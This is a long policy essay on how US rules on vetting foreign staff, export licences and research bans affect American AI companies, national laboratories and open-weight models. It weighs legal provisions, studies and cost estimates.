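The privacy argument starts with the harm secret files did before such laws existed. In the 1960s, American companies sold employers and insurers reports on people's habits and reputations. Congressional hearings found that people could not always check their files and that errors were widespread, according to the website Reactionary International. Congress responded in 1970 with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates such reports.

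Foreign researchers are especially vulnerable to this kind of error. Thousands of people share the most common Chinese names, and an investigator working from English spellings can easily confuse a machine-learning researcher with an army engineer. The researcher could quickly explain the mistake, but only after learning of it. If they lose their job over it, they may have only 60 days to find a new employer or leave the country.

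Lyons overstates the obstacle. The act requires notice, consent and a copy of the report, but it does not forbid questions about foreign ties. It also lifts the notice and consent requirements when an employer already suspects the person of wrongdoing, which is when secrecy matters most. His worry is stronger for routine checks on new staff, because a careful spy gives no grounds for suspicion. Even then, a lab does not need a secret report to ask every employee to declare outside jobs and foreign funding, or to dismiss anyone who lies about them.

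Nevo cites nuclear power as a precedent for screening staff. Plant operators investigate people thoroughly before letting them into protected areas unescorted. Federal rules also require operators to tell people why they were refused and to offer them an impartial review. A narrow federal law could require the same of AI companies. Investigators could withhold an informant's name but would still have to show employees the facts they could correct. Lyons warns Congress to target the Chinese party-state rather than Chinese people, whom he describes as often its first victims. He wants researchers under pressure from Beijing to be able to report it and receive protection. They are more likely to come forward if they can see and respond to what is in their file.

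### What the government has offered

In June, Trump told government agencies to help willing AI companies protect their models. Some of those agencies can search intelligence files, which no company can do. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), these partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, as well as sharing threat intelligence, staging mock attacks and improving data centre security.

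Just Security describes this as a way around the California problem. The government would keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about the person's access. An agency could notice, for example, that an applicant's name appears in the records of a foreign talent programme, a connection no commercial investigator would find.

This would put the secret file in the federal government's hands without making it more accurate. An engineer who loses access on an agency's unexplained advice has even less chance of correcting an error than one whose employer bought a report. The memorandum provides no appeal and states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. It also gives employers little legal protection. A recommendation under a voluntary scheme is probably not the kind of legal requirement that counts as an excuse under section 1324b, so a lab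 that fired a green-card holder because of one could still face a claim.

The memorandum's 120-day deadline for developing the partnerships expired on 3 October. It is unclear whether any lab has received help with vetting. On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) was still urging Washington to treat the labs' security as a national responsibility and not "a private business decision". Meanwhile, the companies have been hiring their own counterintelligence staff.

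### A lab of 1,000 people

These choices can change how many employees a rule covers. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff, including 300 foreign persons, of whom 100 are Chinese citizens. In this lab, 800 people do ordinary work, 180 test unreleased models, and 20 could move the weights or disable safeguards. If each group has the same mix of nationalities, the testers include 54 foreign persons, 18 of them Chinese, and the 20 people with the most sensitive access include six foreign persons, two of them Chinese.

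The lab vets everyone, including citizens. If a light check takes one hour, a review of contacts ten hours and a full investigation 60 hours, the total is 3,800 hours, or about a year's work for two investigators. Fully investigating all 1,000 people would take 60,000 hours, or about a year's work for 33 investigators.

The number of licences depends almost entirely on what the government controls. Suppose only 30 of the testers do work likely to produce controlled answers, and nine of those 30 are foreign persons. The three who are Chinese need licences. A licence exception covers four of the other six, so five people need licences in total. If BIS also controlled the weights, without an exception for employees, the six foreign persons who can move the weights would need licences too. Under a letter like the one in June, all 300 would need licences just to use the company's model.

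The table shows the combined time these people would spend barred from the controlled work, first at the 2025 average of 62 days and then at an assumed 180 days.

| What is controlled | Licences needed | For Chinese citizens | Total wait at 62 days each | Total wait at 180 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some test answers | 5 | 3 | 0.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Some test answers, and the weights | 11 | 5 | 1.9 years | 5.4 years |
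| Any use of the model | 300 | 100 | 51 years | 148 years |

While waiting, the five testers would miss one part of their job, but the 300 would lose a tool that they may use all day for writing code. The lab would also have to prepare 300 applications and then file up to 300 yearly reports. A single company would therefore submit more applications than the 281 licences BIS approved for all Chinese nationals in 2021. If officials approved 85 per cent of the applications for other nationalities and 70 per cent of those for Chinese citizens, roughly in line with past figures for all exports, 60 people would not get a licence.

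With only some answers controlled, the lab might not apply for the three Chinese testers. It could move them to other tests, apply only for the remaining two, and avoid most of the delay. The three would lose the work because of their citizenship, even if the review of their contacts had found nothing wrong.

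## What happens to research when rules on foreign staff tighten?

Moving three Chinese testers to other tests would hardly slow a lab of 1,000 people, but losing most of its foreign staff would slow it. The harm tighter rules would do to American AI research as a whole depends on how many of its researchers are foreign persons, how many would leave or never come, and how easily employers could replace them.

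### How many researchers come from abroad

The most quoted figure, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, is from CSET's *Voices of Innovation*. Using AI papers from 2010 to 2021, CSET listed the 100 US-based authors with the most papers, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a score that combines the two. Removing duplicates left 217 people, 70 per cent of whom CSET classed as "foreign-born or foreign-educated". Fifty came from China and 14 from India.

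That definition is broad. It covers anyone who was born, went to high school or studied for a degree abroad, whatever their legal status, so someone from Ohio with a master's from Oxford would qualify. More than 60 per cent of the group were late in their careers or retired, and about three-quarters had held university posts while publishing the papers. The figure is therefore a better description of the people who built the field than of those who now work at Anthropic or OpenAI.

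*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, classifies researchers by the country of their first degree. It found that 47 per cent of those with papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, had first degrees from China, up from 29 per cent in 2019. Among those working in the United States, 38 per cent had Chinese first degrees and 37 per cent American ones, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. That one-point gap is too small to be meaningful, because the sample was 867 authors and MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of seven percentage points, or more for subgroups. Classifying by first degree also misses some people. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang,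 a developer of OpenAI's video model Sora, who grew up in China but counts as American because he took his first degree at Berkeley.

Later accounts have misreported these figures. Just Security writes that 38 per cent of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences had Chinese first degrees, and that 72 per cent of China-educated researchers work in the United States. Both numbers appear on a web page also titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker* and labelled version 3.0, but they don't match the original study. In that study, 38 per cent was the share among US-based researchers in 2022, when the worldwide share was already 47 per cent. The web page also lists only 16 per cent of China-educated researchers as working in China in 2019. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which uses the original data that Sheehan helped to collect,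 puts that share at 37 per cent, with 56 per cent at American institutions, so the 72 per cent figure is best ignored.

| Who counts as foreign | Group measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Born or educated abroad | 217 leading US-based AI researchers, 2010–2021 | 70% |
| First degree from outside the US | US-based NeurIPS authors, 2022 | 63% |
| Born abroad | Computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates working in the US, 2023 | 57% |
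| On a temporary visa | New computer science doctorates from US universities, 2024 | 61% |
| Temporary resident | Working scientists and engineers with US doctorates, all fields, 2023 | 4% |

The 57 per cent figure comes from the National Science Board, as reported by the university association AAU. The visa figure comes from *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, published by NCSES, the federal government's statistics centre for science and engineering.

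The last row is much lower because most scientists from abroad eventually get a green card or citizenship, and then they are no longer foreign persons under the EAR. NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers* counts about 346,000 naturalised citizens, permanent residents and temporary residents in 2023. Temporary residents, the group closest to the legal definition of a foreign person, made up 39,250 of them, or 11 per cent. Their share was 45 per cent among those who had finished their doctorates in the previous five years and below 1 per cent among those who had finished more than 25 years earlier.

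If 70 per cent of a lab's researchers came from abroad and had the same mix of legal statuses as those in the survey, between 8 and 32 per cent of its researchers would be foreign persons, depending on how recently they had graduated. AI companies hire many young people, so they are probably nearer the top of that range. The survey covers all of science and leaves out people with foreign doctorates, so the true figure could be higher still.

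Replacing foreign staff with Americans would take years. American universities awarded 1,103 doctorates in computer and information sciences to citizens and permanent residents in 2024, and AI companies compete with other employers of computer scientists for those graduates.

### What prosecutions did

The best evidence on tighter rules comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Its stated purpose was to catch economic spies, but prosecutors accused many of the academics they charged of hiding Chinese posts or funding on official forms. Many cases collapsed. Over the same period, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, investigated scientists over undisclosed ties to China, and about a hundred of them lost their jobs.

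Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, studied roughly 100,000 American life scientists. They compared those who had previously published with co-authors in China with those whose foreign co-authors were elsewhere. After the NIH investigations began, the output of the first group fell relative to the second, and the drop was larger when they weighted papers by citations. Since both groups worked with foreigners, a general decline in international collaboration can't explain the gap. The pandemic might explain some of it, because China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries.

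In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used CVs and publication records from before the pandemic. They found that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, compared with other students. Those who attended became 4 per cent less likely to stay in the country afterwards. The output of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States fell by 2 to 6 per cent. These estimates reflect everything that worsened relations in those years, including the trade war and visa delays, so prosecutions can explain only part of them. Hostility seems to have done more to stop people from coming than to make those already there leave.

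Surveys suggest stronger reactions. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. About 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 per cent of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. These shares may be too high because frightened scientists had more reason to answer the survey, and many who thought about leaving may stay.

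A 2024 Stanford brief, based on the addresses scientists gave in their papers, found that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75 per cent after the initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. But the rise was from a low base. If 2 per cent of a group leave each year, a 75 per cent increase means that 96.5 per cent still stay.

### What visa limits did

Studies of visa limits look at ordinary skilled workers, not leading researchers, and they disagree about how much the limits matter. In 2004 the annual cap on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2024) found that multinational companies responded by hiring more people abroad, particularly in Canada, India and China. The most international firms hired about 0.9 people abroad for each visa they failed to get.

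*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) provides a cleaner test. In two years when visa applications exceeded the cap, officials allocated some of the visas by lottery, so only luck separated the companies that won one from those that didn't. Winning an extra visa had no significant effect on a company's patents over the following eight years and at most a moderate effect on its total employment, because the new worker partly displaced somebody else. This is the best evidence that companies can replace foreign staff, at least in routine software and engineering jobs. It is a poor guide to the few hundred people who design frontier models, because the lottery did not test what happens when companies lose them.

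Export rules would also leave companies with fewer alternatives than visa limits do. A company that can't get a visa for a Canadian engineer can employ the engineer in Toronto. A worldwide licence requirement like the one in June 2026 would still apply there. The engineer could do the same work without an American licence only by joining a company outside American control.

### Reporting and vetting are different

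None of these studies tests the effect of a company reporting, vetting or licensing its foreign staff. The NIH investigations come closest to testing a reporting rule, because they enforced a duty to disclose foreign ties. But a scientist who made a mistake on the form risked losing their career and perhaps going to prison, and no study separates the effect of filling in the form from the effect of fearing those penalties. Under most of the proposed AI rules, the company would file the report and pay any fine, so the researcher would have less to fear from the report itself, though an official might still use it to start an investigation.

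The evidence on vetting is mostly testimony. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025), Norbert Holtkamp of the Hoover Institution said that research-security checks cost money and delay science, which gives competitors time to catch up. Kelvin Droegemeier, a former White House science adviser, said researchers spend nearly half their time on administration. That figure covers all paperwork, and neither speaker gave an estimate for security checks alone.

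There seems to be no good study of bans on foreign staff. The closest thing to an experiment is under way at the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and nobody appears to have published the results.

### Are AI researchers leaving?

Most Chinese-educated AI researchers already in the United States had stayed as of late 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 researchers in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. Those years included the China Initiative, the pandemic and much of the first year of Trump's second term. The sample is small, but even allowing for chance, the proportion who stayed is unlikely to be much below 80 per cent.

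Official data show a similar pattern. NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. In computer science and mathematics, the figure for foreign graduates of all nationalities was 75 per cent. The share of new foreign doctorate holders who intended to stay rose from 72.0 per cent in 2018 to 75.8 per cent in 2024, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*.

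The ten who went to China are a small but important group. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 started Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The study does not show that American policy drove him away. Chinese companies can now offer work at the forefront of AI, which few could ten years ago.

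Fewer researchers may be coming to the United States. The American share of NeurIPS researchers fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while China's rose from 11 to 28 per cent. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, so if the number of authors grew at least as fast, the number working in the United States rose by a third or more. China's number grew much faster, largely because more of its graduates stayed at home. The figures therefore don't quite support Diana Gehlhaus of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, who told the workshop that the United States was "already losing" top AI researchers.

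Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more limited. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) cites a survey of international students about a proposal to limit student visas to four years, which is shorter than most doctorates. Of those who planned to finish a doctorate and stay, 18 per cent said they would definitely not have come under such a rule, and another 31 per cent said they probably would not have. The question was hypothetical, so the answers may not match what students would actually have done. Kraus also notes that early government data showed a smaller drop in student enrolment than some observers had predicted.

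No company appears to have published figures on how many foreign candidates declined job offers, or how many staff left, because of the June 2026 order. Researchers deciding where to work were also weighing student visa revocations, science funding cuts and a new $100,000 fee on H-1B petitions, so the order's effect would be hard to isolate even in a careful study. The order may influence recruitment mainly because another letter could follow.

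### The national laboratories

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories do both secret and publishable research, sometimes on the same site, and employ or host thousands of foreign scientists, so they have long faced the problem that AI companies face now. In February 2025, senators held a hearing on how well this arrangement works, published as the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025).

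According to Geraldine Richmond, who oversaw most of the laboratories under Biden, counterintelligence officers and laboratory managers review who a visitor is, what they could reach on site, which projects they would join and who their partners are. A "risk matrix" lists sensitive technologies and the controls each one requires. If the officers and managers disagree, the case goes to an under secretary. Richmond held that post and said no worrying case had reached her.

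Her statement could mean that the reviews worked, or that the laboratories were settling doubtful cases too easily. Paul Dabbar, who held a similar post in Trump's first term and later became deputy commerce secretary, suspected the latter. He had heard that officials had delegated approvals to individual laboratories, so a Chinese employee could recommend a group of visitors from China. He also described a Chinese citizen who moved from a job at a national laboratory to an important quantum project at another agency before anyone there knew of the concerns about that person. AI companies have the same weakness if they don't know whom their competitors have turned away.

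Senator Tom Cotton said that about 40,000 foreign citizens had access to the laboratories in the 2023 fiscal year, including roughly 8,000 from China or Russia, and that almost no Americans get to visit equivalent sites in those two countries. "Access" covers information and technology as well as the premises, so some of the 8,000 may never have entered a laboratory. The total also does not show how many worked on anything sensitive.

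More recent counts use different categories. Officials approved access for about 3,200 Chinese citizens in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting green-card holders. For 2025, a letter published by the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026) lists about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 formal employees. It also lists more than 5,000 occasions when Chinese citizens used the laboratories' research facilities, in person or remotely. One person could appear in several categories, so adding the figures would overstate the number of people.

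In January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked the Energy Secretary to bar Chinese citizens from all laboratory sites, information and technology. They wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to build advanced AI at the laboratories, according to *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). They argued that vetting was not enough because there are too many people to check, China hides their ties to the Communist Party, and the Chinese government can coerce even those with no such ties.

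The first reason is the weakest. A ten-hour review of each of 3,200 people would occupy about 18 investigators for a year, and a 60-hour investigation of each would occupy just over 100. A department with 17 laboratories could hire that many if it had the budget. The other two reasons are more serious, because more investigators won't find a tie that China has hidden well or prevent a threat that an official makes next year. But these reasons apply most strongly to people with sensitive access, and the ban the senators asked for would also cover a Chinese astronomer who publishes everything.

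The proposal may also reach further than its supporters first said. At the 2025 hearing, Cotton said he was not talking about naturalised citizens "or even a legal permanent resident". But the 2026 letter criticises the official count for leaving out green-card holders and calls for a ban on "Chinese nationals", a term that includes them.

Richmond argued in the laboratories' defence that much of their work is open science that will appear in journals anyway, and that Chinese researchers contribute a good deal to it. She offered to send the committee examples. She also said that 88 per cent of Chinese graduates were still in the country after five years and 81 per cent after ten, so most of what they learn benefits American employers. Anna Puglisi, a former counterintelligence officer for East Asia, accepted part of this but pointed out that published papers leave out the knowledge that takes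 the most effort to acquire, such as how to run the equipment and which approaches failed. The same is true in AI, where a colleague in the same office knows about the 50 training methods that failed as well as the one described in the paper.

Congress has already imposed a partial ban. Since April 2025, citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have needed a waiver from the Energy Secretary to enter the three laboratories that design and maintain nuclear weapons. Richmond said the laboratories' directors were ready to comply but worried that adversaries would recruit the people they had to let go. The GATE Act would extend the ban to all 17 laboratories and to Cuban citizens, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). It would also cancel existing approvals and require the department to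 tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days. According to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026), the bill's Senate sponsors said in June 2026 that Democrats were blocking it in committee.

At the hearing, supporters of a ban described thefts but did not say how many visitors had committed them, and opponents praised Chinese scientists without estimating what the laboratories would lose. To help settle the argument, researchers could compare papers, vacancies and security incidents at the three weapons laboratories with those at the other 14, before and after the partial ban took effect in April 2025.

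### Does keeping people out protect a lead?

Supporters of tighter rules can accept that foreign researchers are valuable and still want fewer of them near the most important secrets. A researcher contributes gradually, and someone else might have done part of the same work, while a theft can irreversibly give away years of work in an afternoon. On this view, a country that leads by only a few months should accept somewhat slower research to protect what it has already developed.

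Suppose a foreign researcher is worth $2 million a year more to an AI company than the best available replacement, and theft of its most valuable files would cost the company $1 billion. Excluding the researcher is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the researcher would then join a Chinese competitor and do $2 million of harm there, the threshold doubles to 0.4 points. If the company also limits access so that the researcher could steal at most $50 million worth of files, the threshold rises to 8 points.

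Nobody knows the real risk, but the calculation shows that exclusion makes most sense for people who could copy a frontier model's weights, where even a small extra risk may outweigh the contributions of a brilliant career. The risk would have to be implausibly high to justify excluding someone who works on an ordinary training program behind good access controls. Access limits therefore provide much of the protection that supporters of a ban expect from the ban.

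The argument for keeping foreign staff in the United States is strongest if their departure helps China. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), published by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, calls the contest for AI talent largely zero-sum, because every Chinese-born researcher the United States attracts is one fewer for China. The best-known example of a departure that helped China is that of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. American officials withdrew his security clearance in 1950 because they suspected him of being a communist, and five years later they let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme.

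But the contest is not entirely zero-sum. Flynn and her colleagues found that students put off by American hostility became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries, where China gains little from them. And people who come to the United States sometimes take what they learn back home, as Yang did.

Isolation can hurt Chinese research too. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese scientists who had worked with Americans with those who had worked with Europeans. After the China Initiative began, the first group published with less distinguished co-authors and the quality of their papers fell. The effects were largest for the most productive scientists. This supports the security case more than critics of the initiative usually admit, since slowing a rival is part of the aim. But it doesn't show that the United States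 came out ahead, because American scientists also lost output and no study has measured the two losses on the same scale.

If the American lead in AI is only six months, a theft that saves China six months of work would eliminate it. This weakens Kraus's argument that China is already so close behind that it has little to gain from copying.

### Stricter access, easier immigration

Some proposals would control sensitive work more tightly while letting more researchers settle in the country. At the National Academies workshop, Gehlhaus presented recommendations to deny visas to people with specific high-risk factors, raise the caps on skilled visas, and reform the quotas for green cards. Holtkamp proposed a similar approach to research partnerships, in which allied countries would agree on security standards and how to verify them. Scientists from those countries would then get faster approval,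 as trusted travellers do at airports.

There is a good case for hiring foreign nationals while restricting their access to model weights. A company could hire a Chinese specialist for work that doesn't involve the weights, which would still add to American research and might free a colleague for the restricted project. More immigration would not necessarily bring proportionally more spying, since a foreign intelligence service has a limited number of officers to recruit and run agents. But if its main shortage is of willing recruits, a larger pool of immigrants would help it.

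However, the approach conflicts with current export law, because green-card holders are exempt. If Congress gave green cards to 1,000 Chinese AI researchers, their employers would no longer need deemed-export licences for them. NCSES's *Citizenship status of foreign-born STEM workers* (2026) shows that many people are already outside the rules, since just over half of the 495,000 STEM workers born in China are American citizens and some of the others have green cards.

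A government that wanted both easier immigration and tighter security would therefore have to rely on vetting whose strictness depends on the job, and which also applies to green-card holders and citizens.

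## What would such rules do to open models and shared research?

Vetting people by job requires an employer to do the vetting, and an open project has none. Anyone can download an open-weight model and pass copies on, so its developer has no list of users. A maintainer who accepts a correction to a public code repository may know the contributor only by a username.

American AI companies depend on code that foreigners helped write. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) shows that engineers at Chinese organisations have contributed to PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, and to NumPy, which handles the underlying algebra. American companies also rely heavily on two image-recognition libraries that a Chinese organisation, OpenMMLab, created and maintains.

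Sanctions law has already forced some open projects to distinguish among their contributors. In October 2024 the developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, removed about a dozen Russians from the official list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. The main concern was that some worked for sanctioned companies, and a person's employer is easier to establish than their citizenship. In 2019 GitHub, the largest host of shared code, restricted private repositories for users in Iran, Syria and Crimea but left public ones open to them.

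A nationality check could also backfire by bringing an open model under export law. Open models fall outside that law because anyone may have them, and a developer who refuses foreign persons at the download page no longer offers the model to the public.

### What counts as published

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is outside the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. This rule applies to an open model's weights, whether they count as technology or software, and to the model's code and the paper describing it. An author can also send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign co-author or a journal's reviewers, provided the author intends to make it public if the journal accepts it.

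Many supposedly open models come with conditions. The ACLU (2024) and three other civil-liberties and technology groups warned Congress that a model released for research only, or with a ban on harmful uses, might not qualify as published. A ban on harmful uses seems less likely to disqualify a model, because it limits what people do with the model, not whom they give it to. A developer who approves each applicant and forbids them to share the weights has clearly restricted dissemination. Some Chinese developers now make large commercial users negotiate separate terms, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. A similar licence from an American developer would be a borderline case.

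BIS has made two exceptions to the exemption. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless its source code meets separate conditions, which for some programs include emailing the government the code's location. Files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm also stay under the EAR, even when someone posts them online. BIS could probably write a similar exception for dangerous model weights, since weights also work as soon as someone loads them into a machine.

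Without such an exception, BIS has little power over weights that are already public, because the military-intelligence provision behind the June letter covers only items subject to the EAR. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. One is the day before a release, when the weights are still private and BIS could send the developer a letter requiring a licence. It is unsettled whether publishing the weights would then violate that requirement.

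### Research that nobody has published yet

Section 734.8 of the EAR protects research at an earlier stage. It grew out of National Security Decision Directive 189, which Ronald Reagan signed in September 1985, when officials feared the Soviet Union was collecting American science through universities and journals. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research were to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to classify any work that national security required it to control. Foreign students could therefore take part in most unclassified university research.

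The exemption covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and share its results and the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. A company's laboratory can qualify as well as a university's. A professor can give half-trained weights to a Chinese student without a licence if the group is free to publish them and intends to. The weights become subject to the EAR if the group later decides to keep them private. The ITAR's version is narrower and protects fundamental research only at accredited American universities.

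Research can keep its exemption from the EAR despite some limits on publication. A sponsor may check a paper for secrets it gave the researchers, or delay it briefly to protect a patent. According to an official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), research also stays outside the EAR when a grant requires the Energy Department to clear papers before publication, though a scientist who published without clearance could face penalties under other laws. But if a company can veto a paper for its own commercial reasons, the results lose the exemption for as long as the veto lasts.

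AI safety research often comes close to this limit. Suppose a university lab tests a company's unreleased model. The exemption covers the lab's findings but not the model, which belongs to the company and isn't public. A foreign student's access to the model therefore raises the same licensing questions as a foreign employee's, especially if the company gives the lab the weights.

The lab may also agree to keep a jailbreak secret until the company fixes it. Patents and a sponsor's secrets are accepted reasons for delaying a paper, but the regulation does not mention protecting the public from a dangerous flaw. Details of the jailbreak could therefore be subject to the EAR until the delay ends. They would probably need no licence in most cases, partly because the control list allows for reporting flaws to the people who will fix them, but someone at the university would have to check.

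### The ENFORCE Act

In May 2024 Representative Michael McCaul and three colleagues from both parties introduced a bill that would have reduced this freedom. The text in AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) would have let the president require a licence to export "covered" AI systems. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the bill would have covered any system that had, or "could foreseeably be modified to exhibit", abilities that pose a serious risk to national security, even if the system had safeguards. The examples of such abilities were helping with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and evading human control.

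That definition is hard on open models, because anyone who has the weights can modify them. It might cover both a closed model and an open one with the same abilities, but the open model's developer could do much less to prevent the modification. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned that broad controls could also cover applications with no relevance to national security.

Beyond controlling exports, the bill would have let the president require Americans anywhere in the world to get a licence for activities that might support the design, development, use or repair of a covered system. An American in Paris who fixed a bug in a shared repository could have needed one. This power would not have depended on the nationality of the American's colleagues, but officials could have used licence conditions to keep particular foreigners out of a project.

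McCaul told his committee that the bill would let BIS control closed systems without affecting open-source models, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. City Journal's *Keeping American AI on the Cutting Edge* said that all the new powers were discretionary and that BIS's own rules already kept it from controlling open-source software. Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* said that the bill imposed no new controls and only clarified that BIS's authority extended to model weights.

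Those assurances depended on how officials would use the law. The bill as introduced did not exempt published models, and it allowed licence requirements even for "items that are not subject to control under this subchapter". The existing exemption for published material works by putting that material outside the regulations, so the bill's wording might have overridden it. BIS can also amend its own rules. The ACLU and its co-signers asked Congress to instruct BIS that the exemption covers open AI systems. That instruction would have made McCaul's promise more reliable, with little effect on the bill's purpose.

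The trade group SIIA (2024) objected that licensing suits AI badly because models constantly learn and engineers keep adjusting them. The claim about learning is mostly wrong, since a released model's weights don't change as people use it. But the adjustments are a real difficulty for open models, because outside developers may publish hundreds of modified versions and officials would have to decide which ones needed a new assessment.

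The committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

### Senator Hawley's bill

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader separation in January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. It would also forbid Americans to do AI research in China, or with any Chinese university, company or government body. Individuals who broke the research ban could be fined up to $1 million and organisations up to $100 million, and both would lose federal grants for five years. Green-card holders would also risk deportation, because the bill adds the offence to immigration law's list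 of aggravated felonies.

The research ban depends mainly on researchers' institutional ties. An American could still work with a Chinese citizen employed only by Stanford, but not with one who was also finishing a project for a university in Beijing. Gupta and Reddie point out that many Chinese doctoral students keep such ties until their earlier work is published, and may avoid American universities if they have to cut those ties.

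Gupta and Reddie also argue that the bill would make ordinary sharing illegal, because if an American researcher posts code publicly and a Chinese company downloads it, the download would count as an export. That reading is plausible because the export ban has no exemption for published work, though the Commerce Department might create an exemption in its regulations. The separate ban on transferring research information is less of a threat to public posting. It applies to intentional transfers and, in the clauses on China and Chinese institutions, mostly to those made "directly to or from" them or on their behalf.

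The definitions are broad. "Artificial intelligence" includes any software that uses computation to determine outcomes or collect data, which Gupta and Reddie say covers all software. The import ban would stop American companies from downloading Chinese models, but it could also force them to search PyTorch for code written in China.

Gupta and Reddie report that 19 per cent of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, while 10 per cent of Chinese AI papers have an American one. Both percentages count the same joint papers, so they differ only because China publishes nearly twice as many AI papers as the United States. They don't support Gupta and Reddie's inference that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse. The 19 per cent is still a fair measure of how much American research the ban would disrupt.

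Hawley answers that cooperation helps an adversary. He says in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) that money and data flowing into Chinese AI "will ultimately be used against the United States". This is a serious argument against training engineers at a Chinese military university, but a weaker one against publishing a correction to PyTorch, which American companies also use. Gupta and Reddie add that separation has encouraged China to build a PyTorch equivalent, MindSpore, whose improvements for Chinese chips don't help American users.

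The bill does not appear to have moved since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee.

### What the encryption cases protect

Two lawsuits from the 1990s give publishers of AI code a good free-speech argument. One was brought by Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), two of three appeals judges held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking), in part because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the court decided.

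Peter Junger, the law professor who brought *Junger v. Daley*, wanted to put encryption code online for a course. BIS told him that he needed a licence to export the code in electronic form, but not to export the printed textbook chapter containing it. The appeals court held that source code was protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It then sent the case back to a lower court to consider the relaxed rules. Neither case therefore ended with a lasting ruling that an export control was unconstitutional.

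Training code and research papers fit these precedents closely, but weights fit them less well. In its letter, the ACLU acknowledges the dispute and cites Rozenshtein's argument that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights only instruct a machine. Defenders of weights can reply that researchers study them to learn how models work, and that a paper about a model is hard to check without them. But people don't read weights to learn a programmer's ideas, so a court that followed *Junger*'s reasoning would probably give weights less protection than code.

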